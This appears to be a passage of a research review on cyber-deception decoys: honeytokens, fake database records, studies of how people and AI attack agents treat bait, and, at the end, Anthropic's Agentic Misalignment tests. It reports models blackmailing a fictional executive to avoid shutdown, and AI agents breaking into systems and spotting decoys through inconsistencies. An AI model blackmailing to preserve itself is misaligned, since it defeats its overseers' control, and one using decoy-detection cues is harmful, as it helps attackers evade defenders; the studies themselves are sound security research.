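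For cases where the leaked records are all genuine and several recipients had them, Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina (2011), in *Data Leakage Detection*, calculate how likely it is that each recipient leaked them. They assume that each leaked record came either from a recipient who held it or, with probability p, from somewhere else, such as a web search. To estimate p, the owner can ask someone with the thief's likely skills to find the details of 100 customers by other means. If that person finds 50, the estimate is 0.5.

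If Vₜ is the number of recipients who held record t, and each is equally likely to have leaked it, the probability that a particular one did is (1 − p)/Vₜ. The model treats the records as independent of one another, so the probability that recipient i leaked at least one of them is

Pr[i is guilty] = 1 − Π (1 − (1 − p)/Vₜ)

where the product covers the leaked records that i held.

For example, a company gives agency A the records of Ann, Ben and Carla, and gives agency B only Ann and Ben. All three records turn up for sale, and p is 0.5. Ann and Ben each contribute a factor of 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75 for both agencies. Carla contributes a factor of 0.5 for A alone:

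A: 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 72%

B: 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 44%

If A's copy also contained a fake customer who turns up in the leak, p for that record is practically zero, because nobody could have found an invented person elsewhere. That record's factor is then 0, and A's probability rises to 100 percent. B's stays at 44 percent because the model allows for both agencies having leaked the data.

If the company has only one fake, it should go to B. Everything B holds is also in A's copy, so without a fake, a leak from B would always cast at least as much suspicion on A as on B. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina's rule for placing fakes, which is designed to reduce the overlap between recipients as a share of each one's list, leads to the same choice. A fake cuts B's overlap from 2/2 to 2/3, but A's only from 2/3 to 2/4.

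The independence assumption causes trouble when someone copies a whole file, because the formula counts every row as separate evidence even though all the rows came from one theft. If the agencies shared 20 leaked records instead of two, the formula would put the probability of B's guilt at 99.7 percent even if A had leaked everything, because B held the same customers. A single fake record that only one recipient held is stronger evidence than any number of shared records.

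### How HoneyGen makes a customer

An invented name and a working address may be enough for a mailing list, but a bank's database has dozens of columns that depend on one another. If 20 percent of customers are retired and 10 percent are under 25, a generator that fills in employment status and age separately will produce about 20 retired people under 25 in every 1,000 fake records. The bank probably has none. The shuffled folder listing had the same fault, since every column looked normal but the rows made no sense.

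Bercovitch, Renford and colleagues (2011), in *HoneyGen*, describe a program that learns these relationships from the real data. It works in three phases:

1. The program searches the production database for rules that the real records follow. At the bank, it might learn that retired customers are over 50, or that every loan belongs to a customer who already has an account.
2. It generates an artificial database, including the links between tables, that follows those rules.
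3. It gives each fake record a likelihood score based on how similar it is to the real data.

The third phase is useful because a record can obey every rule and still be odd. A simple score might multiply the share of customers who are retired by the share of retired customers who are a given age. If 20 percent of customers are retired, and 30 percent of those are aged 65 to 69 while 0.5 percent are 51, a retired customer aged 65 to 69 scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and a retired 51-year-old scores 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001. The bank may well have a few retired 51-year-olds, but a fake one is more likely to make a reader suspicious.

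Participants in a test could not tell the high-scoring fakes from real records. As with Bowen's panels, such a test can miss a modest ability to spot fakes unless it includes several hundred independent judgements.

Choosing only high-scoring fakes also creates a weakness that people reading a few records wouldn't notice. A thief with the whole table can work out similar rules and score every row. If all the fakes score above the real records' median, a thief who keeps only the rows below that median gets half of the real customers and no fakes. Giving the fakes the same spread of scores as the real records would be safer, though some would then look odd to a reader.

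### The banker experiments

Asaf Shabtai, who worked on HoneyGen, and his colleagues later studied how people behave around such records in *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens* (2016). Their first study found that users struggled to tell automatically generated records from real ones. The generated records included personal profiles with details such as age, country, eye colour and job title, according to *WiP*.

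In the second study, students played bankers, who could earn a larger commission by breaking the rules and sending a customer to a private lender. The researchers added fake loan requests with large potential commissions to the list. A banker has to open every loan request, whereas nobody has a reason to open Spitzner's fake patient record. Therefore, only sending a fake request to a private lender counts as evidence of misuse.

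Later accounts of the results differ. *WiP* reports that the researchers detected all the diverted loans when 20 percent of the list was fake. A 2016 blog post, *Honeytokens to detect, prevent, and remediate insider threats*, reports that only four of the 173 participants escaped detection, and that detection was close to complete with 20 percent fakes but clearly worse with 10 percent. Neither account establishes that the fakes exposed every offender, because *WiP* counts loans rather than bankers, and the four participants who escaped detection may have been honest or may have cheated without being caught.

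How much a banker steals makes a large difference. If bankers divert loans without regard to which are fake, the probability that they never pick a fake is 0.8 multiplied by itself once for each diversion, or 0.9 if only 10 percent are fake:

| Loans diverted | Escapes with 20% fakes | Escapes with 10% fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% |

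Near-complete detection at 20 percent therefore suggests that each student diverted many loans, or that the large commissions drew them to the fakes. A real employee who diverted one loan a year would be much harder to catch. Such an employee touches only a few records, unlike a thief who copies a whole customer list, so detection depends on the share of records that are fake. A hundred seeds in a large database would achieve very little.

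Shabtai and colleagues also told some participants in advance that the database contained monitored fakes. To the researchers' surprise, these participants behaved no differently. This is weak evidence that warnings don't deter dishonest staff. If the blog post's count is right, at least 169 of 173 people cheated, so hardly anyone was left for a warning to influence. Like Ben Salem's thieves, the students also risked no real punishment.

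### Fakes that are too ordinary or too odd

Spitzner meant the "John F. Kennedy" record to stand out so that a curious employee would notice it. But a careful thief who stole a customer list would probably delete such an obvious row first.

An ordinary name has the opposite problem, because a real person may have it. In a population of 2.9 million, a name that one person in 10,000 has would belong to about 290 people. If the fake record also has a date of birth chosen from a span of 70 years, the chance that one of those 290 people shares it is about 1 percent. For a set of 100 such fakes, the chance of at least one match is about two in three. A company that finds a real person's matching record in a rival's database could mistake it for the fake and wrongly accuse the rival of theft. The company can check the fakes against its genuine records first, but this won't reveal matches with people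 who aren't its customers. Adding a unique customer number makes a coincidence almost impossible, but a thief can delete that column.

Thieves can also check records against outside sources, such as by comparing every address with a postal directory and discarding the ones that don't exist. Using real addresses that the owner controls solves this for a few seeds, but 50 unrelated customers at one address would look strange. Any feature that the fakes share could help thieves identify them. *WiP* describes how researchers recognised decoy Amazon cloud keys from the security company Thinkst because they all contained the same 12 characters.

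A suspicious thief may also look for the customers online. Paradise, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Generation of Automatic and Realistic Artificial Profiles*, describe a program that creates fake members of professional social networks, focusing on their education and employment histories. They designed the profiles to attract people who abuse those networks, but a defender could perhaps adapt the method to give a fake customer an online history. The profile would then have to match the customer record, and each added detail would give a thief more to check.

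Resecurity's fake application in 2025 avoided most of this work by using data leaked in earlier breaches. Records based on real people are more likely to pass an outside check, but using them exposes those people again. Such records are also poor evidence of where a copy came from, because the same data is available elsewhere.

Fake records can also mislead the database's owner. A hundred fake entries in a list of 2.9 million voters have no practical effect on any statistic, but a loan book that is 20 percent fake gives distorted figures. If real loans average $10,000 and the fakes, made large to be tempting, average $30,000, the bank's records will show an average of $14,000. Staff would also process 25 fake requests for every 100 real ones.

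The bank could keep a separate list of the fakes, much as the honeychecker keeps the position of the real password, and use it to remove them from the copy it gives analysts. But if an analyst leaked that copy, it would contain no fakes to show where it came from.

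## Honeyquest and topic matching: measuring how tempting and how suspicious bait looks

People who recognise an obvious decoy, such as the "John F. Kennedy" patient record, leave it alone, and so do people who never notice it. Counting how many people open the decoy therefore doesn't show how many it warned off. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) told the two groups apart by asking people to mark what they would attack and what they would avoid.

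### Two kinds of mark

Honeyquest is an online questionnaire that shows text an intruder might see while attacking a web application. Some screens list files, and others show server settings or messages between browsers and servers. Participants imagine they are attackers. They can mark any line as something to exploit or as a trap, or leave it alone, and they number their marks in the order they would act.

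The study used 174 screens. Eighty were neutral, most of them from real systems. Another 23 contained a real weakness, such as outdated server software. The remaining 71 contained bait of 25 types, such as a file called "passwords.txt" or a fake access token. The 47 participants were 35 security professionals and 12 people who play in hacking competitions. They gave 3,669 answers, taking a median of 19 seconds for each.

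On the screens with bait, participants marked the planted line for exploitation in 37 percent of answers and as a trap in 15 percent. They left it unmarked in the other 48 percent, either marking only other lines (23 percent) or marking nothing (25 percent).

Participants marked something to exploit in 44 percent of answers to neutral screens. That is higher than the figure for screens with bait, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a mark on any line of a neutral screen counts, while on a screen with bait only a mark on the planted line does. The paper's totals imply that a screen had roughly a dozen lines. Participants placed 1.8 marks per answer on average, so random marks would hit any particular line about 15 percent of the time. Participants marked the planted line, with either kind of mark, 52 percent of the time.

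The published 44 percent also seems to leave out 108 answers that contained both kinds of mark. Including them raises the figure to 48 percent and the share of answers in which participants saw a trap on a neutral screen from 9 to 15 percent.

A better baseline would be a genuine line that looks as interesting as the bait. The study has close matches for two file names, which it used both as bait and as real weaknesses. Participants marked "private-key.pem" for exploitation in 66 percent of answers when it was bait and 67 percent when it was a real weakness. For "backup.tar.gz", the figure was 61 percent in both cases. The similar rates make sense because participants saw only the file names and couldn't check what was behind them.

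Overall, participants marked real weaknesses more often than bait (44 percent against 37), which Kahlhofer and colleagues take as a reason to model bait on real weaknesses. That may be good advice, but the matching file names suggest that the gap comes from the choice of examples rather than from any signs that the bait was fake.

### Tempting, suspicious or unnoticed

"Passwords.txt" is the clearest example of bait that looks suspicious. Participants marked it for exploitation in 46 percent of answers and as a trap in 49 percent. For a login request containing a readable password, the figures were 54 and 36 percent. Two decoys were at the other extreme: a fake request to a logging service and a fake case of "mass assignment", a weakness that lets users change data they shouldn't control. At most 14 percent of answers marked these for exploitation, and because so few participants noticed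 them, at most 3 percent marked them as traps.

The counts for individual lines are more revealing. Different numbers of people saw each line, so the useful comparison is between the two counts in a row:

| Line | Type | Exploit marks | Trap marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header containing a developer's access token | Bait | 76 | 27 |
| ".ssh" folder | Neutral | 58 | 1 |
| ".bash_history" | Neutral | 39 | 0 |
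| "passwords.txt" | Bait | 10 | 17 |
| ".sudo_as_admin_successful", an empty file | Neutral | 14 | 22 |
| Header containing a joke about penguins | Neutral | 6 | 27 |

Across all the file listings, ".bash_history" received 151 exploit marks and no trap marks. This file stores the commands a Linux user has typed, which sometimes include passwords. Most users' folders contain one, so an attacker has no reason to wonder why it is there. A file called "passwords.txt" is genuine only if somebody was careless enough to create it, and the attacker has to judge how likely that is.

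The empty file and the joke were both genuine. Some Linux systems create the file automatically, and the joke came from a real website. Participants evidently suspected whatever looked odd, whether or not it was fake.

Bait can therefore be very tempting without looking suspicious, as long as the valuable thing has an ordinary reason to be there. Attractiveness and credibility conflict most when the name makes the value obvious. However, the study didn't test a fake ".bash_history", and such a file would make a poor tripwire because the user's own software routinely reads and rewrites it. A defender would have to put a fake login in the file and wait for someone to try it.

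The surrounding files matter too. Judging from the totals, a second listing with a "passwords.txt" drew about nine exploit marks and only three trap marks, so the same name looked much less suspicious there, although the numbers are small. The difference may be due to what Timmer and colleagues call camouflage.

If opening the file triggers the alarm, a name that tempts 46 percent of intruders is far more useful than one that nobody notices, even if most of the other intruders recognise the trap. But those who recognise it are probably the more careful attackers, and they now know that the system contains decoys. A defender could also plant a less obvious decoy for them.

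These percentages probably don't apply to real attacks, because participants knew that some lines were traps and faced no penalty for a wrong mark. One said afterwards that it was "better [to] mark too much than too little". The ranking may be more reliable. Three of the file names came from an experiment in which Nikiforakis and colleagues placed files on public file-sharing sites, and the names that attracted more download attempts there also received more exploit marks in Honeyquest. But with only three names, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

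### Bait as a distraction

In 313 answers, participants chose to exploit both the planted line and at least one other, and they marked the planted line first in 36 percent of these. That may be close to chance. Someone who marks lines in random order, one of them planted, will mark the planted line first half the time if they mark two lines and a third of the time if they mark three. Kahlhofer and colleagues compare the 36 percent with 50 percent and find that participants clearly did not go for the bait first. However, they also advise against drawing conclusions from the order, partly because people may have read from top to bottom.

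The researchers also tested whether bait draws attention away from real weaknesses. For five types of bait, participants saw a screen with a real weakness and the same screen with bait added. Across 216 such pairs, they marked the real weakness 87 times (40 percent) without the bait and 68 times (31 percent) with it, a relative reduction of 22 percent. Only two types, a fake server address and the developer's token, produced a statistically significant reduction on their own.

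The experiment had no screens with an extra harmless line, so some of the reduction may come from having more to read. The questionnaire also covered only the next move, but a real attacker who tried the bait and failed could return to the weakness later.

### Scoring bait without people

Honeyquest needs people to judge every piece of bait, which is impractical for a program that generates thousands of honeyfiles. In *Automating the Generation of Enticing Text Content for High-Interaction Honeyfiles*, Whitham (2017) proposed a way to calculate enticingness. As Timmer and colleagues describe it, the measure counts the words a honeyfile shares with the real files in its folder and with the rest of the file system.

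Whitham's generators take a document from the folder as a template and replace its words with others from the same folder and nearby ones. A measure that counts shared words will give high scores to the resulting honeyfiles almost automatically. It also misses synonyms, so the count doesn't go up if the real files mention "turbines" and the honeyfile says "rotors".

In *TSM* (2022), Timmer and colleagues replaced the word count with a score based on meaning, called Topic Semantic Matching. It works in four steps:

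1. The program takes a group of related real files, such as the first ten results of a search, and extracts 50 words that represent their main topics.
2. It removes common words such as "the" from the honeyfile and converts the remaining words and the topic words into embeddings.
3. It compares every honeyfile word with every topic word. The similarity is (cos θ + 1)/2, where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. Identical words score 1, and words whose embeddings are at right angles score 0.5.
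4. It adds up the similarities of at least 0.9 and divides by the total number of pairs, including those it left out of the sum.

Suppose the topic words are "turbine" and "blade", and the honeyfile contains "rotor", "blade", "cost" and "meeting". That makes eight pairs. If "blade" matches itself with a similarity of 1, "rotor" scores 0.93 with "turbine" and 0.91 with "blade", and all the other pairs fall below 0.9, the total score is

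(1 + 0.93 + 0.91) / 8 = 0.355

A word count would find only "blade". The threshold matters because even unrelated words have a similarity of around 0.5, so averaging all the pairs would give a honeyfile on any subject a middling score.

The researchers tested the score on 1,800 real documents: Australian customs notices and academic papers about theatre, computer architecture and plants. They generated 498 honeyfiles from these documents and another 160 filled with mock Latin placeholder text. With the 0.9 threshold, honeyfiles scored higher against real files on their own subject than against the others, and the mock Latin scored close to zero. Averaging all the pairs worked poorly, as did a method that compares whole documents. The model that finds topics, the elaborate part of the program, added little, since using the 50 most common words in the real files worked about as well.

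### Similarity and attraction

The score can therefore distinguish a paper about theatre from one about plants, but nobody has shown that intruders prefer files with higher scores. Timmer and colleagues call it a candidate measure and planned to test it on people.

The score relies on the same assumption as *Deception for Cyber Defence*, that a thief will search for the topics of the real files. The assumption is reasonable, but it means the score mainly measures how easily a thief will find the file, which is closer to conspicuousness. The thief then chooses what to open by how valuable it looks. A fake canteen menu in a folder of real menus would score well but would not interest a thief. In Honeyquest, "passwords.txt" drew many exploit marks even though it didn't share a topic with the files around it.

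A high score doesn't make a honeyfile believable either. Two of the programs that generated the test files replaced words with others of the same grammatical type, which left the text garbled. The score still matched these files to the right subjects, just as it matched the more readable files from GPT-2, an early language model. Ordinary words lower the score, so a bare list of topic words would usually beat a well-written report. *Deception for Cyber Defence* treats realism as a separate measure because search engines show snippets of text that must make sense to the thief.

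Researchers also disagree about what a matching topic contributes. *PHANTOM* counts a decoy's fit with the organisation as part of its believability, while Timmer and colleagues count topical fit as enticement. A matching topic may well help with both, but only an experiment with people can show how much. Researchers could ask participants to find something with a search engine that returns real and fake files, then check whether they open higher-scoring decoys more often than the others in the same results.

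### Professional attackers and decoy machines

All Honeyquest participants knew that there were traps. In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues designed an experiment to test how much that knowledge matters. They recruited more than 130 professional red teamers, whom organisations pay to attack their networks and report weaknesses. Each participant worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a network with 50 real machines.

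Some participants' networks also contained 50 decoy machines. These responded to scans much as real machines do, but every attack on them failed. The researchers separately told some participants, "There may be deception on the network." This produced four groups, in which people faced decoys or not and received the warning or not. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results for 123 participants:

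| Group | People | Successful attacks reported, average | EternalBlue attacks detected, average | People who copied valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 2 |

Several machines on the network were vulnerable to EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing. According to one passage in the 2021 paper, the groups with decoys received the warning, but this contradicts the paper's own definitions of the groups and the earlier design paper.

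Participants who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successful attacks. The paper gives their combined average as 1.4, which can't be right if the two groups averaged 2.3 and 1.9, but the gap is large either way. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) similarly reports, from a series of such experiments, that decoys slow down experienced attackers, confuse them and set off alarms.

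When decoys were present, 52 percent of the commands containing a machine's address included the address of a decoy. Half the machines were decoys, so this is about what random choice would produce. Only one of the professionals correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes, commenting that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

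People who had received the warning triggered their first decoy alert after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others, perhaps because they went looking for the deception. They also aimed a common attack program at twice as many decoys (an average of 3.4, compared with 1.7). But only 11 of them triggered an alert by trying to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those who had received no warning.

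Ferguson-Walter and colleagues see the fall in login attempts as another sign that the warning held attackers back. It could also mean that the warning made the decoys less believable, so that people probed them but didn't trust them enough to log in. With the warning, a defender whose alarm depends on someone using a fake login would have caught half as many people, while a defender alerted by any contact with a decoy would have caught no fewer.

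The researchers compared the groups on many measures and, for lack of space, reported only the significant results. With that many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. The delay before the first alert is one of the weaker findings (p = 0.035), while the difference in login attempts is better supported (p = 0.004).

### Suspicion without decoys

Comparing the two groups without decoys, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of suspicion alone. The number of EternalBlue attacks was almost identical with and without the warning. Warned participants reported fewer successful attacks, and a smaller share of them copied valuable files (14 percent against 26), but differences of this size could be due to chance.

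The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. A message confirming a successful EternalBlue attack appeared on the screens of 14 of the 34 people who had received no warning (41 percent) and 7 of the 28 who had (25 percent). If those were the true rates, the researchers would have needed about 130 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

One participant who had received the warning but faced no decoys complained that the network was "filled with deception" and said they had spent most of the day on false trails. Another said they hadn't broken in anywhere because the deception had worked. The warning gave these participants an explanation for their failure, but it did not necessarily cause it.

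At the end of the first day, participants also described whether they believed the network contained deception, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The average was 3.60 with decoys and 2.19 without them. The averages with and without the warning, 3.21 and 2.58, did not differ significantly. Attacking a network with decoys therefore seems to have convinced participants more than reading that it might contain some.

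Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that their network was too tidy for the warning to work. It had no real users and few unexplained faults, so a wary attacker found little to suspect. On an ordinary company network, an attacker who expects deception may mistake harmless oddities for traps, as Honeyquest's participants did with the empty file and the penguin joke. Their earlier pilot studies, on a network in everyday use, suggested this, but a controlled test would need a simulated network with similar irregularities. Until someone runs that test, an organisation that announces decoys without installing any is relying on an effect that researchers tested for in the Tularosa experiment and did not find.

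## Decoys written by language models, and AI agents that meet decoys

In *PHANTOM*, Abraham Weinberg describes a program that tailors fake credentials to a particular organisation, on the theory that a skilled intruder will distrust a key surrounded only by generic names like "passwords.txt". PHANTOM follows fixed rules, but other researchers have used language models to write decoys. Language models now also carry out attacks, so some decoys have to convince them.

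### Credentials fitted to a company

The defender first fills in a profile with the company's web domain, services, databases, cloud region and team names. PHANTOM then inserts these details into eight kinds of credential, including Amazon cloud keys, Git settings and Slack tokens. For an invented payments company at payflow.io, it might label an Amazon key "payflow_payments_api_deploy", whereas a template would use a name like "admin".

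Weinberg rates each credential from 0 to 1 with a believability score:

B = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × context + 0.2 × statistics + 0.3 × human acceptance

The context score rises when a credential contains the company's own names and falls when it contains stock text such as "example.com". The statistics score is higher when random secrets are mixed with readable words, as they are in real credential files. Human acceptance is a calculated estimate that depends mostly on context.

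The test compared 32 credentials from PHANTOM with 32 from fixed templates. Each set had one credential of each kind for each of four invented companies. PHANTOM's credentials scored 0.778 on average, and the templates' scored 0.576. Their format scores were close (0.876 against 0.842), and Weinberg attributes most of the overall gap to context (0.705 against 0.396).

This mainly confirms that the program works as designed, since it inserts company names and the score counts them. Context also makes up 55 percent of the human acceptance formula, so its total weight is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.55, or nearly half. The reported rise in human acceptance from 6.2 to 100 percent means only that 2 of the 32 template credentials and all 32 of PHANTOM's reached a total score of 0.65.

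The three scanners in the test were simulations too. One looked for nine generic strings, another measured randomness, and the third stood in for a machine-learning classifier by looking for references to the company. Together they had a 13 percent chance of detecting PHANTOM's credentials, compared with 39 percent for the templates. Weinberg modelled them partly on TruffleHog and Gitleaks, which search for exposed credentials. But thieves use such tools to find keys, so a decoy that the tools miss may not catch anyone.

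A score like this also misses any mistake that the generator and the evaluator share. As printed, PHANTOM's Amazon key IDs have 17 characters after "AKIA", and the format check expects 17, but real IDs have 16. Two of the invented companies use Microsoft's and Google's clouds, but their profiles contain Amazon region names. Adding company details makes a credential more specific, but each detail has to be correct.

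### Prompts for seven kinds of honeytoken

Two years earlier, in *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!*, Reti, Becker and colleagues (2024) had asked language models to write seven kinds of decoy, including invoices, log files, databases and honeywords. They built 210 prompts by combining different instructions, and scored them mainly on robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website search engines should skip. An intruder may read it to find out what the owner wants to hide.

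Security researchers gave each generated file up to five points for realism and appeal. A file could also get up to two points for correct format and three for similarity to the files of 846 popular websites. The best prompt scored 8.71 out of 10 and the worst 2.39. Ninety-nine prompts got full marks from the researchers and for format, so their scores differed only on similarity.

That score is a poor guide to realism. Real robots.txt files vary so much in length that a file with no entries is only about a third of a standard deviation below the average. An empty file would score about 2.1 out of 3 under the published formula, higher than any of the 20 best prompts, which scored at most 1.71.

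The reviewers could spot problems that the formula couldn't detect. Reti and colleagues give the example of a pet food shop whose robots.txt mentions nuclear power codes, and say they found similar oddities in the files ChatGPT generated. A model asked for something tempting may produce an item that doesn't fit its setting.

### Cheap text and costly consistency

By 2026, a language model could read a system's code and design decoys to fit it. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Claude Opus 4.8 did this for web applications, planning fake pages, credentials and hints for each one. This typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application. Automatic checks then rejected any decoy page whose address already existed on the real site.

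Even so, the links to the decoys carried a label containing "artex", the name of the attacking program. The label appeared in the records of 40 of 58 runs. When the researchers changed it to a neutral one, ARTEX reported planted secrets as genuine on 17 of 51 tasks instead of 10. That difference could be due to chance, and the researchers had also changed other parts of the defence.

A well-written decoy can still contradict other documents. Reti and colleagues prompted for an invoice with five items, including quantities and prices, that suit the company's field. A model can write this in seconds, and the invoice may look perfect by itself. But a thief may also have the company's price list and the customer's order, which the model never saw and the invoice may contradict.

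The same problem arises when a model has to remember what it said earlier. Malhotra (2025), in *LLMHoney*, had 13 models imitate a Linux command line and counted 5.8 to 25.9 percent of their answers as hallucinated. Even at the lowest rate, an intruder who typed ten commands would have a 45 percent chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer, if the errors are independent. Most of these models were very small, and current ones would probably do better. The honeypot also stores fixed answers to common commands and tracks the files an intruder creates, so that they are still there later.

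*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of memory. Language models imitated 16 small web applications while AI agents tried to hack them. Normally the model received every earlier request and answer. In one variant, a second model left out this history when it judged that a request didn't need it. The agent Gemini CLI then recognised 66 percent of the honeypots, up from 38 percent. Replies also became six seconds slower, which could explain part of the increase. But with a faster model, detection rose from 50 to 82 percent while replies slowed by only 0.3 seconds. The agents often said they suspected a honeypot because its answers contradicted earlier ones.

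Stale dates can give away a decoy. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for cloud systems, warns that AI attackers can quickly check large amounts of data for such signs. In the position paper *HoneyContent*, Pappa and Roberts suggest presenting decoys as parts of one storyline, which might make them seem more authentic to people and agents.

### AI models answer Honeyquest

The most direct comparison between people and AI models uses the Honeyquest questionnaire. Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026), in *Hacking the Hackers*, a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, report how 21 models answered the same 174 questions as the 47 people in the original study. The models marked the bait for exploitation 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people. They marked obvious bait, such as passwords and keys, at rates between 83 and 100 percent.

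Prinos and colleagues conclude that AI attackers are easier to catch than human ones. But the models also marked 77.6 percent of the real weaknesses, compared with 44 percent for people. Since the models marked bait and real weaknesses at almost the same rate, they may have marked more of everything. A figure for harmless lines would settle this, but the white paper doesn't give one. Marking more lines would also explain why bait did not distract the models from real weaknesses, although it had distracted people.

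When a model identified a trap in its reasoning, it attacked the trap anyway 73 percent of the time and avoided it 20 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, wrote that an extremely old server version might be a honeypot "but worth probing". Attacking a suspected trap isn't necessarily a lapse in judgement, because a wrong mark in the questionnaire carried no penalty. The task also asked the models to look for traps, so mentioning one is weak evidence that they would suspect traps unprompted.

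In the white paper's own figures, later versions in two model families took the bait less often, which seems to conflict with its claim that more capable models are no better at resisting bait. The rate fell from 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77 percent for Opus 4.7 and 73 percent for Opus 4.8, and from 82 percent for GPT-5.4 to 72 percent for GPT-5.5. The lowest rate among the 21 models was 61 percent, still well above the human average.

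In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, hrbrmstr (2026) points out that each model answered in a single turn, with no tools and no memory. An agent in a real attack can try a password and see what happens.

### Agents that can check what they find

Opus 4.8 behaved very differently with tools. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, it had to break into web applications and did not submit a planted secret in any of 80 runs with decoys. ARTEX, which ran on a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reported one as genuine in 30 of 110 runs. Both had instructions to verify any shortcut that looked too convenient. The comparison is rough because Opus wrote its answer to a file, while the researchers had to extract ARTEX's from its findings and output. Opus 4.8 had also planned the decoys, which may have made them easier for it to recognise.

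The 73 percent in the questionnaire and the zero in the live test are compatible because they measure different reactions. A mark in Honeyquest means that an item seemed worth trying, while a submitted secret means that the agent believed it was real. A decoy that seems worth trying is enough to set off an alarm, but not to mislead an attacker.

Agents may also never look at a decoy. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) placed several decoys beside a real leaked key on a small test server. In two sessions, a model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored them all, took the real key and copied the protected records in six requests. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a decoy. A smaller model used the decoy in 19 of 20 sessions and never got the records.

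The decoy worked because it was at the address the model had been instructed to try, so the high rate is little evidence of how tempting the key looked. Ghifiardi also ran 20 sessions with the leak removed and no decoy, and the model failed in all of those too, so the decoy added a way to detect the attack but prevented nothing further.

One of Ghifiardi's trials raises a problem for companies that use AI agents as staff. An agent with legitimate access already had the correct key, but it found the decoy, chose the decoy instead and lost its access. Another legitimate agent, running on a different model, saw the decoy and left it alone. Spitzner argued for honeytokens on the grounds that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch one, but an AI agent may touch one just because it looks useful.

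In an earlier experiment, *Perry* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about 90 percent of its commands on decoys. It stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of 30 with them. If decoys made no difference, both thefts would still fall in the trials without decoys about 6 percent of the time, so the evidence that decoys prevented theft is weaker than the evidence that they wasted the agent's effort.

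### Agents that suspect too much

Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries* covers 951 attacks by ten models on an Amazon cloud environment. According to Tracebit, decoys triggered a warning before the attack succeeded in 95.9 percent of the runs that compromised the environment. Telling a model that deception might be present could sharply reduce the number of full compromises, so suspicion can protect real targets as well as expose decoys.

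hrbrmstr notes that this seems to conflict with the Honeyquest results, where models named traps and attacked them anyway. The cost of acting may explain some of the difference. Unlike a model answering a questionnaire, an agent in a live system has limited time, and if it avoids everything suspicious it may leave real targets alone too. In the Tularosa experiment, a warning alone had no clear effect on people.

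Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes a more extreme case. The company planted a fake security report that described real files and accounts as decoys. Without the report, four models reached at least one of their objectives in 39 of 40 runs. With it, they did so in 2 of 40, and some gave up early without testing whether the report was true.

More capable models may be harder to fool this way. When Tracebit combined the report with eight other techniques, the same four models never reached an objective, but OpenAI's Astra reached one in 8 of 10 runs. Prior knowledge also helps agents recognize decoys. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) found that agents identified 19 percent of honeypots unprompted and 97 percent when told about known signs.

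An agent that calls everything a decoy can also have a high detection rate. In *Honeyval*, all the agents knew that they might meet a honeypot, and on average they recognised 24 percent of those run by language models. Gemini CLI recognised more than the others, but it also called real applications honeypots at a similarly high rate, so Vero and colleagues consider its judgements unreliable. Researchers who place agents among an invented company's files also need to test them on real files, because an agent that calls the invented files fake might say the same about real ones.

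## Fabricated company files in tests of AI agents

Files invented to test an AI agent have to stay believable for the whole test, not just until an alarm goes off. The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran AI models as agents in simulated companies and gave them a reason to turn against their employer. It tested 16 models from several developers, according to Fortune (2025).

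### The planted emails

In the blackmail experiment, the model played "Alex", an agent that handled email at a fictional firm called Summit Bridge. Some messages in its inbox showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut Alex down at five o'clock that afternoon, and others showed that Johnson was having an affair. The instructions didn't mention blackmail, so the model had to connect the two facts itself.

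Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, also lists corporate espionage among the harmful actions that models took to reach their goals or keep their autonomy. The blackmail stopped when the researchers removed both the threat of shutdown and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's.

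The percentages come from repeated runs with the same emails, so they show how consistently a model reacts to this inbox but give little idea of how it would react to a different one.

### A story with one way out

The usual criticism is that the scenario was rigged. The two key facts appeared close together in a small set of emails, whereas a real agent might find them weeks apart among thousands of unrelated messages. The model also had few ways to save itself without doing harm.

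Anthropic itself conceded that putting the important facts side by side may have made blackmail unusually salient, and compared this to Chekhov's gun, the dramatist's rule that a gun on stage in the first act must go off later. A model trained on a lot of fiction may use the affair simply because it is there. According to Fortune, Anthropic also stressed that it had set up the tests to force the models to act in certain ways. It defended this by saying it wanted to find out whether models would ever do such things, and said it knew of no case in real use.

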